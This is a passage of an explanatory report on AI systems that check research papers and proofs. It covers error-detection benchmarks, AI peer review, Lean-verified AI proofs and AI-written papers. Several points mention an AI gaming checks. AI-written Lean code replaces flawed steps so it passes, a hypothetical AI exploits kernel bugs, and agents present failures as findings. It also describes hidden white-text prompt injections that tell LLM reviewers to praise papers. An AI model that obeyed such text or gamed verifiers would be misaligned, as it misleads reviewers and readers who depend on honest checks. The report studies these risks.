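If these rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60). This is a rough estimate. The 60 papers were not typical, because the checker had marked at least one flag in each as potentially substantive. The researchers also graded their own system, and the mistakes they planted may have been easier or harder to find than natural ones.

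The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices can't fully explain the increase, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Authors may be making more mistakes or packing more mathematics into each page.

### Why 60% is not twice as good as 29%

The checker's 60% can't be fairly compared with the 29% for human reviewers in the largest planted-error experiment, because the tests were too different. The human reviewers were looking for flaws such as biased randomization in medical trials. The checker was looking for wrong formulas, miscalculations and faulty cross-references in AI papers, and a reader can confirm many of those errors from the page alone.

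The reviewers also had to judge the whole paper, while the checker only had to find mistakes. This difference may matter a lot, since beginners who answered COBPeer's specific questions found far more reporting gaps than the usual reviewers did.

A fairer test would give people and models the same flawed papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could identify some flaws of this kind. This suggests that models have an advantage on some errors, but one small experiment can't show how large.

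### How detection rates have risen

Early results were poor. SPOT, a benchmark from 2025, contains 91 errors from 83 published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. According to the survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), no model tested found more than 21.1% of the errors or had a precision above 6.1%, and repeated runs rarely found the same error. The precision figure may be too low, because a model would get no credit for finding a real error that was missing from the answer key.

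FLAWS, another benchmark from 2025, has 713 papers, each with an inserted error that undermines one of its main claims. GPT-5 did best, but its first ten guesses included the error only 39% of the time.

Newer systems do much better. Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on the 29 errors in SPOT that involved equations or proofs in mathematics and computer science. PAT found 89.7% of them, while a single run of its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the original 21.1%, because the subset of errors suited PAT and the grading was more lenient. The published corrections might also have been in the models' training data.

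Three other tests from 2026 used planted errors:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight subject areas.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.
- Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning.

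| Errors | Best system tested | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT, all 91 errors (2025) | Best of the models then available | 21% |
| FLAWS, 713 planted errors (2025) | GPT-5 | 39% |
| 90 planted in AI papers (2025) | Checker built on GPT-5 | 60% |
| Planted in eight subject areas (2026) | Review system using GPT-5.5 | 72% |
| 100 planted in psychology (2026) | GPT-5.5 | 71% |
| 177 planted in astrophysics (2026) | Skepthical | 71% |
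| 180 planted in machine learning (2026) | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% |
| 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT (2026) | PAT | 90% |

The trend is clear, but the share of errors a model finds depends heavily on the test and the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of the errors in the SPOT subset and 42% of Litvak's. In astrophysics papers, it found only 12% of the planted errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report, and 37% when they gave it detailed instructions. An editor who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for a review may therefore catch far fewer errors than the best published rates suggest.

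Models still have trouble noticing missing information. Every system in Litvak's test missed the same seven errors, all of which he had created by deleting something. In one paper he removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and none of the systems flagged the omissions. This is a serious gap because selective reporting usually leaves no visible error in the paper.

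Faulty reasoning is also hard to catch. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers, each with one error planted in a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, although it used a much smaller model than most of the others. Some of the errors counted as missed appeared in its working notes but not in its final review.

### How scientists rate AI criticisms

Kim and colleagues studied whether AI reviews would be useful to real authors, which planted errors can't show. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it was significant, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

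| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human on the combined measure because more of its criticisms were significant, although it was wrong almost twice as often. The other two models' combined scores were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated human's.

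The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine. They describe this as a stricter standard for the AI, but it probably raised the models' scores, since a reviewer limited to five points will leave out the weaker ones. Top-rated humans made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, while GPT-5.2 made only 259, so an author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible would still have done better with the best human reviewer. The ratings are also partly subjective, since two scientists rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

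No human reviewer had raised about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct and 48% passed all three tests, so many would have been useful additions. The scientists particularly valued the AI reviewers' checks of statistics and source code. One admitted to rarely reading authors' code because it takes so long.

The most common complaint was that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. In a review of a particle physics paper, GPT-5.2 asked for details that physicists at CERN keep within their collaboration and are not expected to publish. AI reviewers also criticized papers for omitting things they contained. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of air pollution for failing to correct a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave its equation.

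### A panel of AI reviewers

Journals use several reviewers partly because each notices different things. Kim and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers also notice different things by comparing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. The pairs of criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AI systems and 3% of the time when both were human.

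Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter. If two reviews of five points each share one point, one of the 25 possible pairs of points matches, or 4%. If two reviews of ten points each share two, only two of 100 pairs match, or 2%, although a fifth of the points are shared in both cases. Adjusted for average length, a criticism by an AI reviewer had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI review, compared with about 0.3 between human reviews. The AI reviewers still overlapped about three times as much.

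This overlap makes a second or third AI reviewer less valuable. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made. If the three models had chosen their criticisms independently, together they would have raised 61% (1 − 0.73³), but they raised only 46%. They commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers had commented on, so they often made a different criticism of the same part.

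Overlap among AI reviewers also makes their agreement less informative. If three of them object that a physics paper omits its internal calibration files, they may all be making the same mistake about the field's customs. As with Goldman's non-independent experts, their agreement may then add little evidence beyond a single reviewer's objection.

Pooling different models can still catch more errors. The best system in Litvak's experiment found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system caught 71.6%, and six models together caught 83.3%. Litvak's figures show considerable correlation between the models, although he calls them surprisingly uncorrelated. Seven of the 100 errors escaped all 11 systems he lists. If the systems had missed errors independently, there would be only about a 2% chance of even one error escaping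 them all.

A panel that mixes human and AI reviewers looks more promising. An AI reviewer and a human reviewer made the same point in about 5% of pairs, not much more than two humans did, so replacing one human with an AI reviewer hardly reduces the variety of points the panel makes. Adding an AI reviewer to an existing panel would be even safer, because the journal would keep all its specialists.

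### What conferences have learned

For the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one clearly labeled AI review in addition to its human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that their system wrote all of them in less than a day for under $1 per paper.

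The organizers received 5,834 responses to a survey about the human and AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and dwelt too much on minor issues. About 54% found the AI reviews useful, but only 14% of committee members said one had changed their evaluation of a paper. Almost half said the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught.

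The survey can't show what share of the errors the AI reviews caught, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 flaws in papers from the previous year's conference. Their system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It caught more of the correctness errors (76%) than of the flaws in how a paper presented its significance (45%).

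Google offered PAT to authors before they submitted their papers to two other conferences. At STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, 97% of the authors who responded said they would use it again, but only 56% said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. People can evidently be very happy with a tool that often makes things up if it is sometimes right about something important. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) quotes one author as saying that PAT had found a bug that made a proof "entirely incorrect".

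PAT reviewed about 4,500 papers at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues report that 90.7% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, puts the figure at 73.3%, based on more responses.

A better measure is how many authors had to fix something, since an author who spends an hour repairing a proof has presumably confirmed that it was broken. At ICML, 35% of respondents whose papers contained theory said PAT had found significant gaps in it that took more than an hour to fix. At STOC the figure was 12%. But the ICML survey drew only 869 responses, and authors whom PAT had saved from an embarrassing mistake may have been more likely to respond.

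Two randomized trials tested other uses of AI in reviewing. At ICLR 2025, an AI system gave reviewers private feedback on their reviews, mostly asking them to make vague comments more specific. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) found that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Acceptance rates did not change significantly. The trial shows that AI feedback can make reviews clearer, but it provides little evidence about catching errors because the system was not designed to suggest new criticisms.

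At ICML 2026, the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Kim, Deng and colleagues found almost no difference in the papers' scores or acceptance rates. This is not surprising, because neither policy allowed reviewers to ask a model for a paper's weaknesses. In an anonymous survey, however, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted using one in a prohibited way.

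NeurIPS designed a more direct experiment for its 2026 conference. Reviewers work without AI, with a language model they can use freely, or with a model and more structured guidance.

### Old papers and published analyses

AI checkers can also search for errors in published papers. In 2024 a widely reported study warned about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. It gave 60 times 7,000 as 42,000 instead of 420,000, which made exposure look ten times closer to the safety limit than it was. The mistake inspired volunteers to start the Black Spatula Project, which uses language models to look for similar errors. *Nature* reported in 2025 that the project had checked about 500 papers, while a company called YesNoError had checked 37,000 in two months. Nick Brown, co-inventor of the GRIM test, looked at 40 papers that YesNoError had flagged and found false alarms in 14.

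A model can also spot deeper problems. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) reports that every model tested flagged a 2021 gesture-recognition paper as having probably trained and tested its system on the same people, which would explain the system's near-perfect accuracy. The 2026 paper treats the models' agreement as a sign of reliability, but AI reviewers overlap so much that their agreement is weaker support than the same verdict from several independent experts.

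Checking an analysis properly requires the data and code. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could help with such checks by randomly assigning 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and the rest had an AI system do the work with as little guidance as possible. Human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced published results about equally often. The AI-led teams' success rate was 57 percentage points lower than the human-only teams'.

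The human-only teams also found more major errors, on average 0.7 more per team than the AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than the AI-led ones. Perhaps the assisted teams trusted the AI too readily, or spent time managing it instead of reading the code. But the experiment used models from 2024, and AI systems have become much better at programming since, so the gap may now be much smaller.

A more recent workflow for political science, by Xu and Yang, has researchers decide in advance which statistical tests to run and uses AI for the tedious job of getting old data and code to work. This could save much of the time that teams at the Institute for Replication spend on each paper. *PaperDoctor* (2026) describes a checker that takes a draft with its code and data and reports errors in the text, problems with the code, and problems reproducing the results.

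Getting a paper's code to run is easier to automate than noticing when the code does something other than what the paper describes. The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study sometimes noticed such mismatches. For one quantum physics paper, GPT-5.2 compared the equations with the code and showed that readers could not tell which version of the method the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, checked this.

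### The cost of false alarms

Most AI flags now seem to be correct, at least on papers like those in these tests. Zubeldia and colleagues ran their systems on unaltered papers and found that fewer than 10% of most systems' flags were clearly false. That figure may be too low, because other AI models did most of the judging and the researchers did not count ambiguous flags as false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among those from the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

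Even when precision is high, people have to verify the flags. Bianchi's checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, or less than $1,250 for 2,500 papers, but it produced about 11,650 flags. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, verifying them all would take over 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

The same problem arises in reviewing a single manuscript. In Litvak's experiment, the best system made about 51 comments per paper. An editor who spent three minutes on each would need more than two and a half hours, longer than *BMJ* reviewers spent, on average, on an entire review. The pooled systems that caught 93 of the 100 errors made about 364 comments per paper, including duplicates.

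The best time to use a checker is probably before submission. Authors know their own work and can often dismiss a false alarm in seconds, as Cohen-Addad and Woodruff found at STOC. They also have a reason to fix a real error before anyone else sees it. A false alarm about a published paper does more harm, because the authors may have to defend themselves in public and the editor has to decide who is right.

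If AI reviews start to influence publication decisions, authors will also have reason to manipulate them. Some have put hidden instructions in their manuscripts, for example in white text on a white background, telling any language model that reads the paper to praise it. The organizers of ICML 2026 hid instructions in submitted papers to help identify reviewers who broke the conference's policy by giving a paper to a language model, and found several hundred such reviews.

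Software can find hidden text fairly easily. It is harder to deal with an author who reruns the journal's own checker on a draft until it flags nothing. This is useful if the author fixes each error, but deleting the sentence that revealed the error would remove the flag just as well, and the checkers in Litvak's test were worst at catching omissions. Journals could make errors harder to hide by requiring authors to submit their data and code, so that a checker can examine more than the text.

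## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

AI reviewers still miss many errors in papers, and people have to sort out the false alarms. Mathematicians can check a proof more strictly by writing it in a language precise enough for software, called a proof assistant, to verify every step.

### A proof the referees could not certify

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space, the share filled by oranges stacked in a pyramid. The proof combined some 300 pages of text with a large body of computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, gave it to 12 referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the calculations, and the journal published it despite this.

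Few papers are refereed so thoroughly, and some doubt still remained. Hales therefore led a project, finished in 2014, to write a version of the proof that a computer could check from beginning to end. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that this took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code.

### How a proof assistant works

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, some Aⱼ and the statement "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ". The last entry is the theorem. Anyone could check such a list without understanding it, but mathematicians rarely write one because it would be enormously long. They skip steps they expect other specialists to fill in, and a referee has to judge whether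 the gaps can be filled.

Proof assistants make complete proofs practical. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. The user writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof as code. Lean expands the code into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects them. The proof can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

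For example, take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. The formal statement needs a definition, such as "a whole number is even if it is twice some whole number". The proof then has three steps:

1. Call the even numbers m and n. By the definition, m = 2a and n = 2b for some whole numbers a and b.
2. Offer a + b as the number whose double is m + n.
3. Cite the library's theorem that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b).

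The kernel checks that a + b is a whole number and that the cited theorem gives exactly the equation needed. If the author had given a × b by mistake, the cited theorem would not give that equation and the kernel would reject the proof. But if the author had mistyped the definition as "a whole number is even if it equals some whole number", every whole number would count as even, and the kernel would accept the proof even though the theorem would be useless.

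The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an AI system without trusting the system. AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. At the Kepler project's pace, that many lines would have taken 520 work-years. This comparison slightly overstates the AI's advantage, because its code tends to be longer than necessary. Later pruning cut one AI-written proof about sphere packing from 500,000 lines to 200,000. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

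### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes below a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

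On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean and also covered the corresponding statement for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. There was no paper. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*), which would have taken a referee more than 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

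The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. The Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the same hypothesis in the ordinary way, without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

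### Whether the code proves the right theorem

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

Buzzard first considers whether the formal statement matches the intended one. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but the mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy, as the mistyped definition of "even" did, is more dangerous because the proof will then pass.

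Mathlib already contained the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year before the proof, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. Since the statement came first, neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to suit the proof. Preregistration similarly helps keep researchers from adjusting a hypothesis to suit their results.

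Other statements are much harder to vet. Stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of code beyond what is already in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false.

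Readers may also assume that the code proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One of the papers claims to settle an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

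Someone also has to compile the code, which can require a powerful machine. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so the company gave him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann code without errors and obtained identical files.

Code that compiles may not prove the theorem it appears to prove. An author could change a definition somewhere in 17 million lines so that "Riemann hypothesis" meant something trivial, or assume the hardest part as an extra axiom. The communities therefore put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem had the same statement. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the proof used only Lean's three standard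 axioms.

### Whether a kernel bug could be responsible

Buzzard's remaining question is whether the proof exploits a mistake in the kernel, as another proof had done a few months earlier. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written independently by another programmer, both wrongly accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that each program had failed to check a different thing, and that the false proof exploited both omissions.

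The case shows why treating several checkers as independent is risky. A human or AI author looking for a loophole can keep revising a false proof until every checker accepts it.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is skeptical of independent checkers for a different reason. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But two days later, de Moura reported that an AI search had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems well worth having if people keep it up to date.

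Sutherland ran several checkers on the Riemann proof within hours of its release.

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted all 175,187 modules of the code |
| nanoda | Accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche, latest version | Accepted the full proof in just over three minutes |
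| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | No verdict, because they did not support one type of definition in the proof |

The last row shows that a checker can fail to accept a valid proof. This wastes time but doesn't let an error through. The communities' statement the next day listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof.

The most reassuring result comes from con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem as long as standard set theory is consistent. This proof also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed, which adding more checkers that use the same logic could not settle. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause errors, so its developers translated it into another programming language to make con-ron.

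The checking is somewhat circular, because models from the same family worked on both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, con-leche. De Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under a programmer's close supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked that proof. Still, a false Riemann proof would have had to get past every other checker, including several that third parties had written in different languages, so it is much more likely that the proof is correct.

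Joachim Breitner, the programmer who supervised Claude, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more worried. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the release, before the checks were complete, he said that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use Lean's flaws to prove a false statement. He still bet that the proof would stand, partly because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction, while several without one had. For instance, a sign error had invalidated three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which came with Lean code.

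This record is encouraging but short. Nobody has systematically checked many of the October results against Buzzard's four questions, so some misstated theorems may have gone unnoticed.

### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians have a certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they don't yet understand, whereas the referees of the Kepler proof understood much of the argument but could not certify it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He put first a readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids, then a proof about the related Navier–Stokes equations that still needed proper writing, and last the Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean. Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they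 can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, and that this will probably take years.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. The hard part is proving an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers. Well-understood methods then show that a zero to the right of the critical line would violate the bound, and a symmetry of the zeta function rules out zeros to the left. Readers can follow this outline, but the proof of the bound draws on a great deal of modern number theory.

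Mathematicians need explanations partly because they reuse the ideas in a proof. Tao (2026) warned in September that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. He also thought a solution would not radically change how scientists model the weather, since they already know from experience what the equations can and cannot do. A kernel checks a proof about sums of even numbers in the same way as one about the Riemann hypothesis, so it cannot help mathematicians judge which results are important.

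A certificate is also weak evidence that any written proof accompanying the code is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof published with an earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean can repair or replace a step so that the code passes the check. The theorem is then true, but a student who studies the written proof may learn a mistake. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof.

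Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result doesn't prevent experts from agreeing about a particular statement, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, but it is a good reason to have people vet the definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof raise a related concern about plans to translate all of mathematics as fast as possible. They fear that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

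Most people who believe the Riemann proof is correct are still relying on others. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Hardwig would probably call the appeal reasonable, because many people competent to find a fault looked for one, using tools that examine every step. Anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the exported proof and repeat the check.

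### Why the method does not extend to data

A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In pure mathematics the premises are a few axioms that nearly everyone accepts, but in an empirical paper they include claims about the world that a proof assistant cannot test, for example that a computer assigned patients to treatments at random or that a questionnaire measures kindness.

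The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water. The recent proofs show that a solution can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed grows without limit in a finite time. The theorem is true of the equations, but real water can't do that, so the theorem also identifies conditions under which the equations stop being a good model of water. Only observation can show how well they describe water under other conditions.

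Formal proof could still catch some coding errors in the calculations of empirical work, like those the Institute for Replication's teams found. Someone would have to specify exactly what the code should do, and a badly chosen analysis would pass if the code carried it out correctly.

A proof checker such as Lean would also accept a valid derivation from fabricated data. A researcher could use it to prove that the result of the car insurance study on honesty followed from its forged spreadsheet.

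## Checking AI-generated research that cannot be formally proved

Most research depends on data, which no proof assistant can check. AI-generated results therefore need the same review, rerunning and replication as results from people, and the number of papers waiting for those checks is growing fast.

### More papers than people can read

Researchers use the website arXiv to share preprints, which are papers that have not yet been through peer review. Volunteer moderators screen them before they are posted. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026.

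On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month and called the rule a stopgap. Gault (2026) reports that moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors who split one study into several papers. A small share of authors took up much of the moderators' time, so other papers could wait for days or weeks.

The limit had no visible effect on the total in its first month. Submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with the monthly growth of about 3% needed to double submissions every two years. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting.

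Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteers have, not on how much science people are doing. The objection is reasonable because the limit treats careful and careless authors alike. arXiv's one-year ban for submitting AI "slop", introduced in May 2026, is better targeted, but somebody has to detect the slop first. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026).

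Reviewers also miss AI mistakes that anyone could find with a search engine. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues looked up the references in 4,841 of the accepted papers and confirmed 100 invented citations across just over 50 papers. One paper contained at least 13. One citation credited "John Doe and Jane Smith" and another credited "Firstname Lastname". At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and the conference had told them to look out for invented citations.

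*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) reports the NeurIPS board's reply that even if 1.1% of the papers had such references, their content was not necessarily wrong. An author might, for instance, have asked a language model to format a real reference and not noticed that it changed the details. GPTZero sells the software that found the citations, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but readers can check its examples themselves. The examples are stronger evidence of poor checking than of poor science, since they show that neither the authors nor the reviewers had looked up the references.

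### AI-written papers that passed review

Reviewers have also approved papers that AI systems wrote. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with a machine learning idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Its developers submitted three unedited papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, where the standard is lower than at the main conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Sakana AI, the company behind the system, says that this was above the average acceptance threshold and better than 55% of the human-authored papers. The developers then withdrew the paper, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand.

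Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, explain why an acceptance like this is weak evidence of good research. AI papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and announce only those that are accepted. Lu and colleagues disclosed all three of their submissions, but other developers may not. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, someone who submitted ten such papers would have an 80% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.851¹⁰).

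Human help also makes acceptances hard to interpret. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that its developers used to produce a paper accepted by ALIFE 2026. They thoroughly checked and edited that paper before it was accepted, and they take responsibility for its claims, presenting the system as a tool. The acceptance is therefore evidence only about what people can do with the system.

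Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required AI systems to be the main authors and also used them as reviewers. It received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete, according to *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025). Three AI reviewers assessed the other 253, and a human expert then assessed the 79 highest-scoring papers. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the AI reviewers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

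*The Denario project* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 48 papers, only five of them fully AI-generated. One of the five came from the Denario system and received the maximum score. Yet Denario's developers say the work used a very limited data set and a short training run on a laptop, and would need improvements before they could consider sending it to a journal. The top score apparently reflected the paper's promise more than its reliability.

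No human expert assessed the 174 papers that the AI reviewers ranked lowest, so the conference can't show how many good papers the AI reviewers overlooked. It also provides little evidence about laboratory science, because *Science or Slop?* (2026) classifies 178 of the 247 submissions as computer and data science.

### What closer checks have found

People who already know a question well can judge an answer more thoroughly than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues worked with researchers who had submitted two papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's research question, without the answer, to an AI agent, which is a model that can plan and carry out long tasks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers as if for the conference,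 giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but their judgment was poor. They gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or hand-picked data sets, and then presented the failures as findings. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the grader called "a huge leap".

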